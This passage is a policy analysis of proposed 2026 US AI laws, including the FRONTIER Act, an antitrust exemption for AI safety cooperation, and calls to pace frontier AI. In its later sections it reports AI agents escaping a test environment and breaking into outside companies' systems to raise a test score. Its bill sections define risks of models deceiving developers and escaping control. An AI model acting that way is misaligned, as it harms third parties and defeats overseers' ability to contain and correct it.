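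On 18 June more than 130 organisations, including Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the Service Employees International Union, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), conceded that transparency from the largest developers and training for workers were worth having, but said Congress could pass those measures on their own merits. The signatories wanted a federal minimum that states could build on, as the Consumer Federation's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) explains, so even a narrow preemption clause would not fully satisfy them.

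Demand Progress, which organised the letter, overstated the draft's effect by describing it as a federal ban on states regulating AI. The text left states free to regulate how businesses use AI. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported a more precise complaint from Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who objected that the draft had no protections against discrimination by AI systems in jobs, housing and health care. General civil rights laws would have stayed in force, so she was objecting mainly to what the sponsors had left out.

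More than 200 state legislators, from both parties and 42 states, warned in a letter published by ARI (2026) on 16 June that the draft would limit their power to act while the technology was changing fast.

House Democrats were divided between a group ready to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), which also reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. A party panel that included Ted Lieu of California was already considering which AI policies to take up if Democrats won the House in November. Members who expected to win had a reason to wait, since they could write a bill in 2027 without giving up state laws. Trahan also faced pressure at home, where a coalition that included Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of Indivisible,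 a progressive network, sent her a letter of protest on 17 June, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Preemption was supposed to attract Republicans, but the party's leaders in Congress stayed silent or noncommittal, Beecher Local reported. Industry groups were divided. Some opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, generally supported the effort but disliked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that its data-sharing rules would expose trade secrets. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Andy Jung (2026) argued that no preemption law could pass without support from both parties. By mid-June the sponsors had a bipartisan text but had not shown that they had the votes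 in either party.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal legislation in June. In its blueprint, OpenAI repeated its 2024 argument against SB 1047 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic's proposal was stricter, with mandatory testing and government power to block a model's release. Altman had proposed similar measures to the Senate in 2023 and called similar ones disastrous in 2025.

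The Obernolte–Trahan draft gave the government no such power. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the draft's rules, but a developer that published its framework, hired its auditor and filed its reports could release any model. If an auditor found that a company's violations posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor had up to seven days to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

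### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The 74-page bill kept only the parts of the June draft that dealt with commerce. It dropped the sections on schools, jobs and cybersecurity, along with the antitrust protection for sharing information about cyber threats. It also dropped the section on whistleblowers, whose complaints would have gone to the Labor Department. A different House committee oversees that department, so the omission probably meant one fewer committee chair could claim jurisdiction over the bill.

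Houchin said that in the week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She argued that companies should not be able to keep such incidents private.

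The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorted developers mainly by how much they spend. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, even if it has no revenue. A large frontier developer has both taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months. A very large one has both taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Franklin said that tying the rules to spending would spare start-ups.

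Consider three invented companies, each of which has trained a model above the threshold:

- Alder has spent $3 billion of its investors' money over three years and has taken in $10 million. It is only a frontier developer, because its revenue is too low for the large tier. It must publish a report if it releases a model, and it must report critical safety incidents. It needs no framework and no auditor. The June draft would not have covered it at all.
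- Birch has spent $12 billion and taken in $4 billion, half of it last year. It has spent enough for the top tier but has not earned enough, so it is a large frontier developer. It must publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department, pay for a yearly audit, and normally report every three months on the risks of using its own models internally. The June draft would have required a licensed auditor twice a year.
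- Cedar has spent $30 billion and taken in $40 billion. As a very large frontier developer, it has all of Birch's duties and must also retain a licensed verification organisation.

Alder shows that the tiers would let a well-funded company build a very capable model, use it only internally, and never have to write a safety plan. The official in charge could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them. For the same reason, the official could not lower the threshold of 10^26 operations if better methods let companies train dangerous models with fewer.

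#### Audits and assessments

The FRONTIER Act split the June draft's audit in two. Birch's yearly audit would check only whether Birch had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no federal licence, and neither Birch nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Cedar would undergo the same audit, but its licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The verifier would report to the government and Cedar at the same time, at least every six months. Cedar would then have 14 days to describe what it had fixed or planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough.

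The bill itself does not require Cedar to adopt the verifier's recommendations, although regulations could make some of them compulsory. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would write those regulations and license verifiers. Few companies would qualify as very large, so verifiers might depend on a handful of clients for their income. The sponsors seem to have recognised this problem, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the verifiers' independence.

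#### Which risks count

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
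- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" narrow the definition. If a model acting alone stole $200 million from each of ten banks in unconnected attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would reach $1 billion. The June draft had no such limit. But the new bill added cyber weapons to the list, and it now counted a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted in its comparison with state laws that the June draft left deception out.

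### Emergency orders

The most important addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike a licensing regime, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer go ahead unless the Secretary intervened, and the Secretary would have to justify intervening.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on Cedar on 1 March. The Secretary would normally have had to give Cedar notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip that step if the danger was too close. Cedar would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asked that day, the Secretary would have to rule by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could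 renew it only by finding that the danger still existed.

Until a final order replaced the provisional one, Cedar could challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose about six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

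The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it appears to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that definition covers a model that poses a material risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well require something closer to an emergency.

As a concession to developers, the section would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction imposed on that ground outside the section, though officials could still use laws that serve other purposes.

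### A narrower but permanent limit on states

The July bill would stop states from placing new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers in three areas: publishing information, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. States could still pass laws on child safety, how businesses use AI, and their own purchases of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, which makes the loss of the federal whistleblower section less serious in states that have them.

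The sponsors were targeting specific state laws, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause's wording is less precise, so a state might argue that an existing law does not impose "new" obligations. The clause also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the bill to regulate, so a company that trained a model just under the threshold could be free of both federal duties and state rules on catastrophic risk.

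The June draft would have returned these powers to states automatically after three years. That limit was also gone, so Congress would have to pass another law to restore them.

The table compares the two texts and gives the available evidence on who wanted each change.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Evidence on who wanted the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest tier | Trained a frontier model; revenue above $50 million last year | Trained a frontier model; no minimum revenue | State laws already worked this way |
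| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million last year | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Franklin wanted to spare smaller companies |
| Outside review | Licensed auditor twice a year for all large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones | NetChoice had objected to the auditing rules |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | New York and Illinois had chosen 72 hours |
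| Registration | None | Yearly statement and fee for large developers | New York and Illinois had similar programmes |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Anthropic had asked for a power to block releases; the sponsors' statements do not mention it |
| Whistleblowers | Federal protection from retaliation | None | The sponsors kept only the commerce sections |
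| State laws barred | Any law specifically regulating model development | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | ARI, state legislators, unions and consumer groups had attacked the broader clause |
| Length of the bar | Three years | No end date | No clear evidence |

The evidence is strongest for preemption. Trahan's office said it had narrowed the clause, and tightened the rules on audits and reporting, during seven weeks of feedback on the draft. Peters likewise credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. Several other changes brought the federal text closer to the state laws it would replace, which made the bill easier to defend against the charge that Congress was lowering standards.

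### Reactions to the July bill

The narrower clause won over some AI safety groups. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He also thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, found it meaningfully better than the June draft but said important issues remained. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked it because it covered only a handful of companies.

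Trahan's office chose favourable statements, mostly from organisations that specialise in AI. None came from the unions and consumer groups that had led the campaign in June. Those groups had asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, but the July bill still did not let states set stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

Some of the bill's supporters saw a flaw in its timing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. As introduced, the bill would limit the states immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the licensed assessments could begin as late as a year after the government had licensed a verifier able to do them. Subramanyam, a sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" and said Congress needed something that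 could pass.

In August David Sacks, who had helped shape the White House's position on state laws, came out against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans register their cars and take driving tests. The comparison fits Anthropic's proposal better than the FRONTIER Act, which would not require officials to test a model before its release. But the Act does resemble car registration in that a large developer would have to file a yearly statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. It would also create a new federal office with power to write rules for AI developers, which the White House had advised against in March. Sacks's objection therefore suggested that Trump might not sign even a bill with support from both parties.

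## The bill to let AI firms share risks and agree on delays, July 2026

On 23 July, the day they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also backed a second bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which one supporter calls the CATS Act. It would let companies share information about certain dangers of AI without breaking antitrust law, and let rival developers agree to delay or limit their models.

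Permission to agree on delays would change the law much more than permission to share information about risks. Companies can probably share most information about threats already, if their lawyers let them, but an agreement to hold back products is the kind of conduct that courts have often condemned.

### Why companies wanted clearer rules

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article by two supporters of the bill who had advised its sponsors, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested for years that antitrust law kept them from cooperating on security. It reports that in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blamed their own lawyers. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which the article cites, predicted that cautious legal departments would not let ordinary staff cooperate with other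 companies without some official reassurance. For example, a researcher who discovers how to trick her company's model into helping with a weapon may suspect that the same trick works on a rival's model. She could warn the rival in minutes, but a lawyer may need much longer to decide whether she is allowed to.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration, leaving firms with less official reassurance. The guidelines were generic, but lawyers could learn from them how enforcers would assess a joint project. Business review letters were too slow for firms that needed to share an urgent warning, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act is better suited to formal contracts than to phone calls.

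The most specific evidence concerns distillation, training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, a sponsor of the bill. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so any one account could pass for a busy customer's. OpenAI and Google published similar reports. Each company sees only the attacks on its own service, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that they compare details such as network origins and patterns of behaviour.

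The obvious place to do so is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also testified that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

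This is good evidence of what the members did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. An exemption would benefit the Forum, and Just Security's article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Some useful cooperation is probably already legal, as the article also accepts.

Sharing information would not solve every problem the companies described. When Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, it limited access to trusted partners. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A limited release keeps a model away from foreign labs for a while, but those labs can copy a comparable model if a rival sells it openly. Developers might also want to give government testers more than the 30 days before release that a recent executive order suggests, but a company that waited 90 days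 on its own could lose customers to one that did not. In both cases the companies would have to agree on timing, and such agreements carry the greatest antitrust risk.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies made the same complaint about cybersecurity a decade earlier. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some were reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April the agencies announced that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and companies remained uncertain. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats or help one another against them. Just Security's article acknowledges that the Act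 may have changed little about what was legal, and that its main value was the certainty it gave companies.

By early August 2026, the agencies had not taken the first step for AI. In April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. When the agencies asked for comments on replacing the withdrawn guidelines, groups as different as the research organisation RAND and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute urged the agencies to cover AI security.

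The 2015 Act offers no precedent for joint delays. It is also temporary, while the CATS Act has no end date. MeriTalk reported that in late 2025 the 2015 Act was in force under a short extension to 30 January 2026.

### Who and what the bill covers

The bill takes several definitions from the 2015 Act, including its definition of antitrust law. That definition covers the federal antitrust statutes, the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with federal law. A company could therefore use the exemption against many state antitrust claims.

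Almost any organisation outside the federal government could use the exemption, including start-ups, chip makers and cloud providers as well as large AI developers such as Google. The bill's protections have no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending, although its long title mentions "frontier model risks".

The cooperation must concern the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

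- be stolen, copied, turned into a weapon or built by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security
- give substantial help to someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially weaken the ability of those responsible for an AI system to monitor it, control it or shut it down
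- improve itself or other AI autonomously, where this creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above, or that benefits one of the four countries

The CATS Act would not protect companies that cooperate to address fraud, discrimination, job losses or most dangers to children. For the dangers it does list, the required level of risk is fairly low. The act requires only a "potential" for harm, which need not be imminent, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require an imminent catastrophic risk.

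The definitions also exclude ordinary commercial copying. If an American rival distilled a model to make a cheaper product, that would not count unless the copying created another listed danger or served one of the four countries.

### Sharing information and help

The information-sharing clause protects two or more organisations that exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one company could lend another its engineers to fix a security flaw.

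The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill defines that phrase to let an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If Google warned OpenAI about a group of suspicious accounts, for instance, OpenAI would need to keep the details from its sales staff.

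Another clause bars companies from using information sharing as a cover for price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. A similar list in the 2015 Act also includes exchanges of customer lists and of plans for future competition, which the CATS Act omits. There is a practical reason to omit them. Companies hunting for fraudulent accounts need to compare customers, and companies discussing a delay need to reveal when they plan to release their models. But the same information would also help companies that wanted to avoid competing.

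The ban on boycotts could complicate efforts to stop distillation. Companies could share a list of suspect accounts, but if they agreed to refuse service to everyone on it, a rejected customer might call that a boycott. To be safe, each company would have to decide separately whom to refuse. Alternatively, the companies could treat the refusal as a joint limit on the use of AI, which would fall under the bill's clause on delays and require notice to the government.

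### Agreeing to delay

The delay clause would protect agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. For example, two companies could agree not to train any model above a certain size. The bill does not limit how long an agreement can last or require an outside test to confirm the risk.

Before the delay starts, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the Department's approval and there is no waiting period, so they could suspend work the same day. The Department would not have to reply, and its silence would not prevent it from suing later.

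The clause that rules out price-fixing and market division applies only to information sharing, not to agreements on delays. This omission probably matters little for prices. The delay clause would not protect a promise to charge the same subscription fee, because such a promise does not delay or limit AI.

Market division is a harder case. One developer could agree to keep its models out of hospitals and another to keep its models out of power companies, with both saying they were protecting critical infrastructure. The delay clause allows them to limit the deployment of AI, and no other clause expressly forbids them to divide the market. A plaintiff would have to rely on the requirement of an exclusive security purpose. The drafters may have worried that a ban on boycotts or market division would cancel the exemption, since a plaintiff could describe many joint delays in those terms. But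 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, was wrong to say that it keeps safeguards against price-fixing and market allocation "fully intact", because the bill expressly preserves them only for information sharing.

### Burden of proof, secrecy and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relies on it would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for a security purpose. The bill would not stop anyone from suing. Courts rarely settle a dispute about motive before the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so even a company with a strong defence could face a long and expensive case.

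The notices to the Justice Department would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records, and officials could not choose to publish them. As a result, customers might never learn from the government why a model was delayed.

The bill also allows the Department to use a notice only in connection with its power to seek an injunction, a court order stopping the conduct. Read literally, this would prevent the Antitrust Division from passing a warning about a dangerous model to CAISI, which tests AI models. The companies could tell CAISI themselves, but the bill would not require them to.

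The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect the companies if they failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

That second ground is unusual for antitrust law because it concerns danger instead of prices or choice. An administration that saw speed as essential to national security could argue that a pause by American developers would help China catch up. But if the companies proved their purpose and the pause did not increase the risks, the Attorney General could not block it just because customers were paying too much. Only the Attorney General could argue that a pause was making the world more dangerous, so a private plaintiff would have to attack the companies' motives or show that they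 had not met the bill's other conditions.

### Latta's amendment to the defence bill

In June, Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the House version, had tried to pass an antitrust exemption faster by adding it to H.R. 8800, the House's NDAA for fiscal year 2027. He and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, submitted it as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the text of that bill. It was number 581 of more than a thousand proposed amendments.

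The Rules Committee let members offer more than 300 amendments on the floor and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. It did not allow Latta's, which the committee's page for *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists as "Submitted" and not as "Made in Order". The House therefore never voted on it, so it is impossible to say how many members opposed the idea. The defence bill passed on 23 July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Latta introduced his exemption as a separate bill the same day. Senators also tried to put an exemption into the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

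The July bill expressly covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" on delaying AI. The June amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for delaying AI, but it did not clearly protect an agreement to delay.

The amendment would also have given enforcers more power than the July bill does. Companies would have had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and either could have removed their protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, so a lawyer could hardly have promised a client that the exemption would last. Under the July bill, the FTC receives no notice, and the Attorney General must persuade a court to remove the protection.

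Other changes put more emphasis on China. The sponsors moved theft by a hostile country from fifth to first in the list of risks and added the word "distilled" to it. A few edits narrowed the exemption. For example, the sponsors removed harm to economic security from the infrastructure category, and the bill now covered self-improving AI only if it created a "substantial" risk, rather than a "reasonable" one as in the June text. Schiff did not say in his announcement of the bill who asked for any of these changes.

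### Two developers agree to wait 60 days

Suppose two developers, Elm and Hazel, each plan to release a model on 1 September. Both models are much better than any public one at breaking into computer networks. On 25 August the companies agree in writing to keep them off general sale until 31 October. In the meantime, each will let selected hospitals, banks and government agencies use its model to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. Both companies expect Chinese labs to start distilling whichever model they can reach first.

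#### Under existing law

Elm could wait on its own with little antitrust risk, but Hazel might then take its customers. Their agreement solves that problem but exposes them to claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act. A software company that had planned to build a product on Elm's model sues for triple damages. Its lawyers ask the judge to treat the written agreement as an output restriction, which is illegal per se. If the judge agrees, Elm and Hazel cannot justify the agreement by citing the threat from China.

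The developers would have a better chance under the rule of reason. They could argue that 60 days is short, that other developers were still competing, and that customers suffered little. They might also argue that preventing theft helps competition by encouraging investment in new models, though no court has tested that argument on a pause in AI. Relying on public safety alone would be risky, because the Supreme Court rejected that defense in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). Asking for a business review letter first would not help much, since the delay would probably be over before the Justice Department replied.

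#### Under the CATS Act

Elm and Hazel could probably show a covered risk, because they fear distillation by China and their models could substantially help someone build an offensive cyber weapon. Keeping the models off general sale limits their release, so the delay clause applies.

The companies have to notify the Antitrust Division before the delay starts on 1 September. A letter on 31 August would be in time, even though they agreed to the delay six days earlier, because the bill requires notice before they carry it out, not before they discuss it. If they sent it on 3 September, they would risk losing the exemption.

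When the software company sues, most of the argument is about motive. Elm and Hazel produce their notice, their test results and the records of their meetings. The plaintiff looks for messages that suggest another reason for the delay. Suppose a Hazel executive had written that the delay would give the company time to catch up with Elm. The bill does not say how much commercial motive is "insubstantial", so one such message might not defeat the exemption, but a series of them could. Almost any joint delay helps the slower company, so a jury may find it hard to tell whether that company agreed to the delay for that reason or merely benefited from it.

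If Elm and Hazel also promised not to cut the price of their older models before 31 October, the bill would not protect that promise, and courts would treat it as price-fixing. It could also ruin their defence of the delay by suggesting that they wanted to protect their profits. If they decided in October to wait another 120 days, they would need to send a new notice, because the first one described a 60-day restriction. The bill would still not require anyone to approve the longer delay.

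Suppose a third developer, which never joined the agreement, releases an equally capable model in mid-September. Chinese labs can distill that model, so the delay no longer keeps the ability from them. The Attorney General might argue that Elm and Hazel are making things worse by denying their models to thousands of companies that need better defences. If a judge agreed that this was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk, the court could order the two companies to end the agreement, even if their motives were honest.

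The bill would clearly make Elm and Hazel safer, but not immune. Their protection would depend on what their employees had written and on how a judge assessed the risks. They would still have no way to stop the third developer.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 5105, with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Latta's House version, H.R. 9914, had eight original cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. Besides Obernolte, Trahan and Whitesides, the cosponsors included Darrell Issa, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat.

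All four lead sponsors presented the bill as a national security measure in the announcement *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Schiff wanted to stop China from stealing American advances in AI and using them against the United States. Banks said the country must not lose the AI race, and his office's announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), described the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. Latta talked about protecting hospitals, water systems and the power grid. Whitesides, whose district has a large aerospace industry, worried that someone could exploit AI models or turn them into weapons.

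None of the four mentioned delaying models in their quoted statements. The announcement's summary did, but only for the "deployment of high-risk AI models". The clause itself also covers development and training, and it is not limited to high-risk models. Republicans who would never vote to slow down American AI could still support a bill against Chinese theft, so cosponsoring the bill is only weak evidence that a member supports joint pauses.

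Fourteen organisations endorsed the bill. Google was the only frontier developer among them, and it praised the sharing of threat intelligence and work on common standards but did not mention delays. Other endorsers included trade associations, the right-leaning America First Policy Institute and several AI safety groups, among them the Alliance for Secure AI, which had doubted in June that the Great American AI Act justified preemption. The CATS Act would leave state AI laws unchanged. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argued that once companies could cooperate legally, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". No union or major consumer group endorsed the bill, nor did the antimonopoly groups that object to any exemption.

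The bill concerns only antitrust law, so the House and Senate each sent it to their Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. Because it was separate from the FRONTIER Act, a dispute over safety duties or state laws need not delay the exemption. The separation also meant that Congress could let AI companies cooperate without requiring them to do anything about safety.

The Law Reform Institute, a group that develops legislative proposals, wrote its own proposal on the subject in 2025, advised the sponsors' offices on the CATS Act and then endorsed it. In a Just Security article that disclosed the institute's role, its president, Tim Schnabel, and another supporter argued that the bill's conditions would make abuse "highly unlikely". Their claim is reasonable for the information-sharing clause, which explicitly lists forbidden conduct, but less convincing for the delay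 clause, under which companies would decide for themselves when to stop competing and inform the government by secret letter.

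## Washington's answer when AI companies asked to slow down together, September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly asked for government help to coordinate a slowdown among rival AI companies. The bill that would let the companies agree on delays had been introduced seven weeks earlier. Most of the replies from the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress amounted to telling the companies to look after safety themselves. A company that slows down alone has little to fear from antitrust law, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk violating it, and few of those who replied that month addressed this problem.

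### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

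On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers argued that society might one day need extra time to deal with new risks, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

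The signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, a distinction the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That made the statement easy to sign for people whose employers were still training larger models. The request did not mention antitrust law. But if the tools worked, someone would have to decide when to use them, and if the companies decided jointly, they would again face the problem of the Sherman Act.

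### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat who was already a lead sponsor of the antitrust exemption, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the first bill in response to the letter, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the bill as a direct response to the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signers.

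The bill has three parts, all of them about measurement:

- CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop new models on their own.
- Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed and how the company had arrived at those estimates.
- Federal tests of a model before its release would have to check directly whether it can carry out AI research by itself.

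Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were automating research. The July breach supported his point, because no federal agency had known about the test in advance.

The bill would not limit how fast developers move. Its sponsors describe the power to request figures as an addition to testing agreements between government and industry, and Whitesides spoke of what should happen "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators". A developer that never signed such an agreement would probably have to disclose little. Even so, the figures would be useful for pacing AI development. Two companies that wanted to limit how much of their research AI does unsupervised would first need a common way to measure it, as would a government that wanted to enforce such a limit.

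### Pressure builds in early September

State legislators went further than the July signers. On 4 September, the legislators who led the drafting of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the developers, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their letter could not protect a company that took the advice, because state legislators cannot waive federal antitrust law and the attorneys general of their own states could still sue.

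A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at more than 10 per cent within ten years, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent thinks Anthropic uses such warnings to market itself. Members of Congress took them more seriously, and several new bipartisan efforts on AI began within a week.

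### What Amodei proposed

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the OpenAI breach. He argued that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

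He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He thought current models were capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. By pacing he meant that companies could keep training models but should take long enough to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had.

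His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
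3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The antitrust request is in the second step, where Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". This applies more to an agreed limit on progress than to common safety standards, because such a limit looks much more like an output restriction. He did not specify in that step whether he wanted agency guidance, an exemption or a binding order to slow down, and these would protect the companies to very different degrees.

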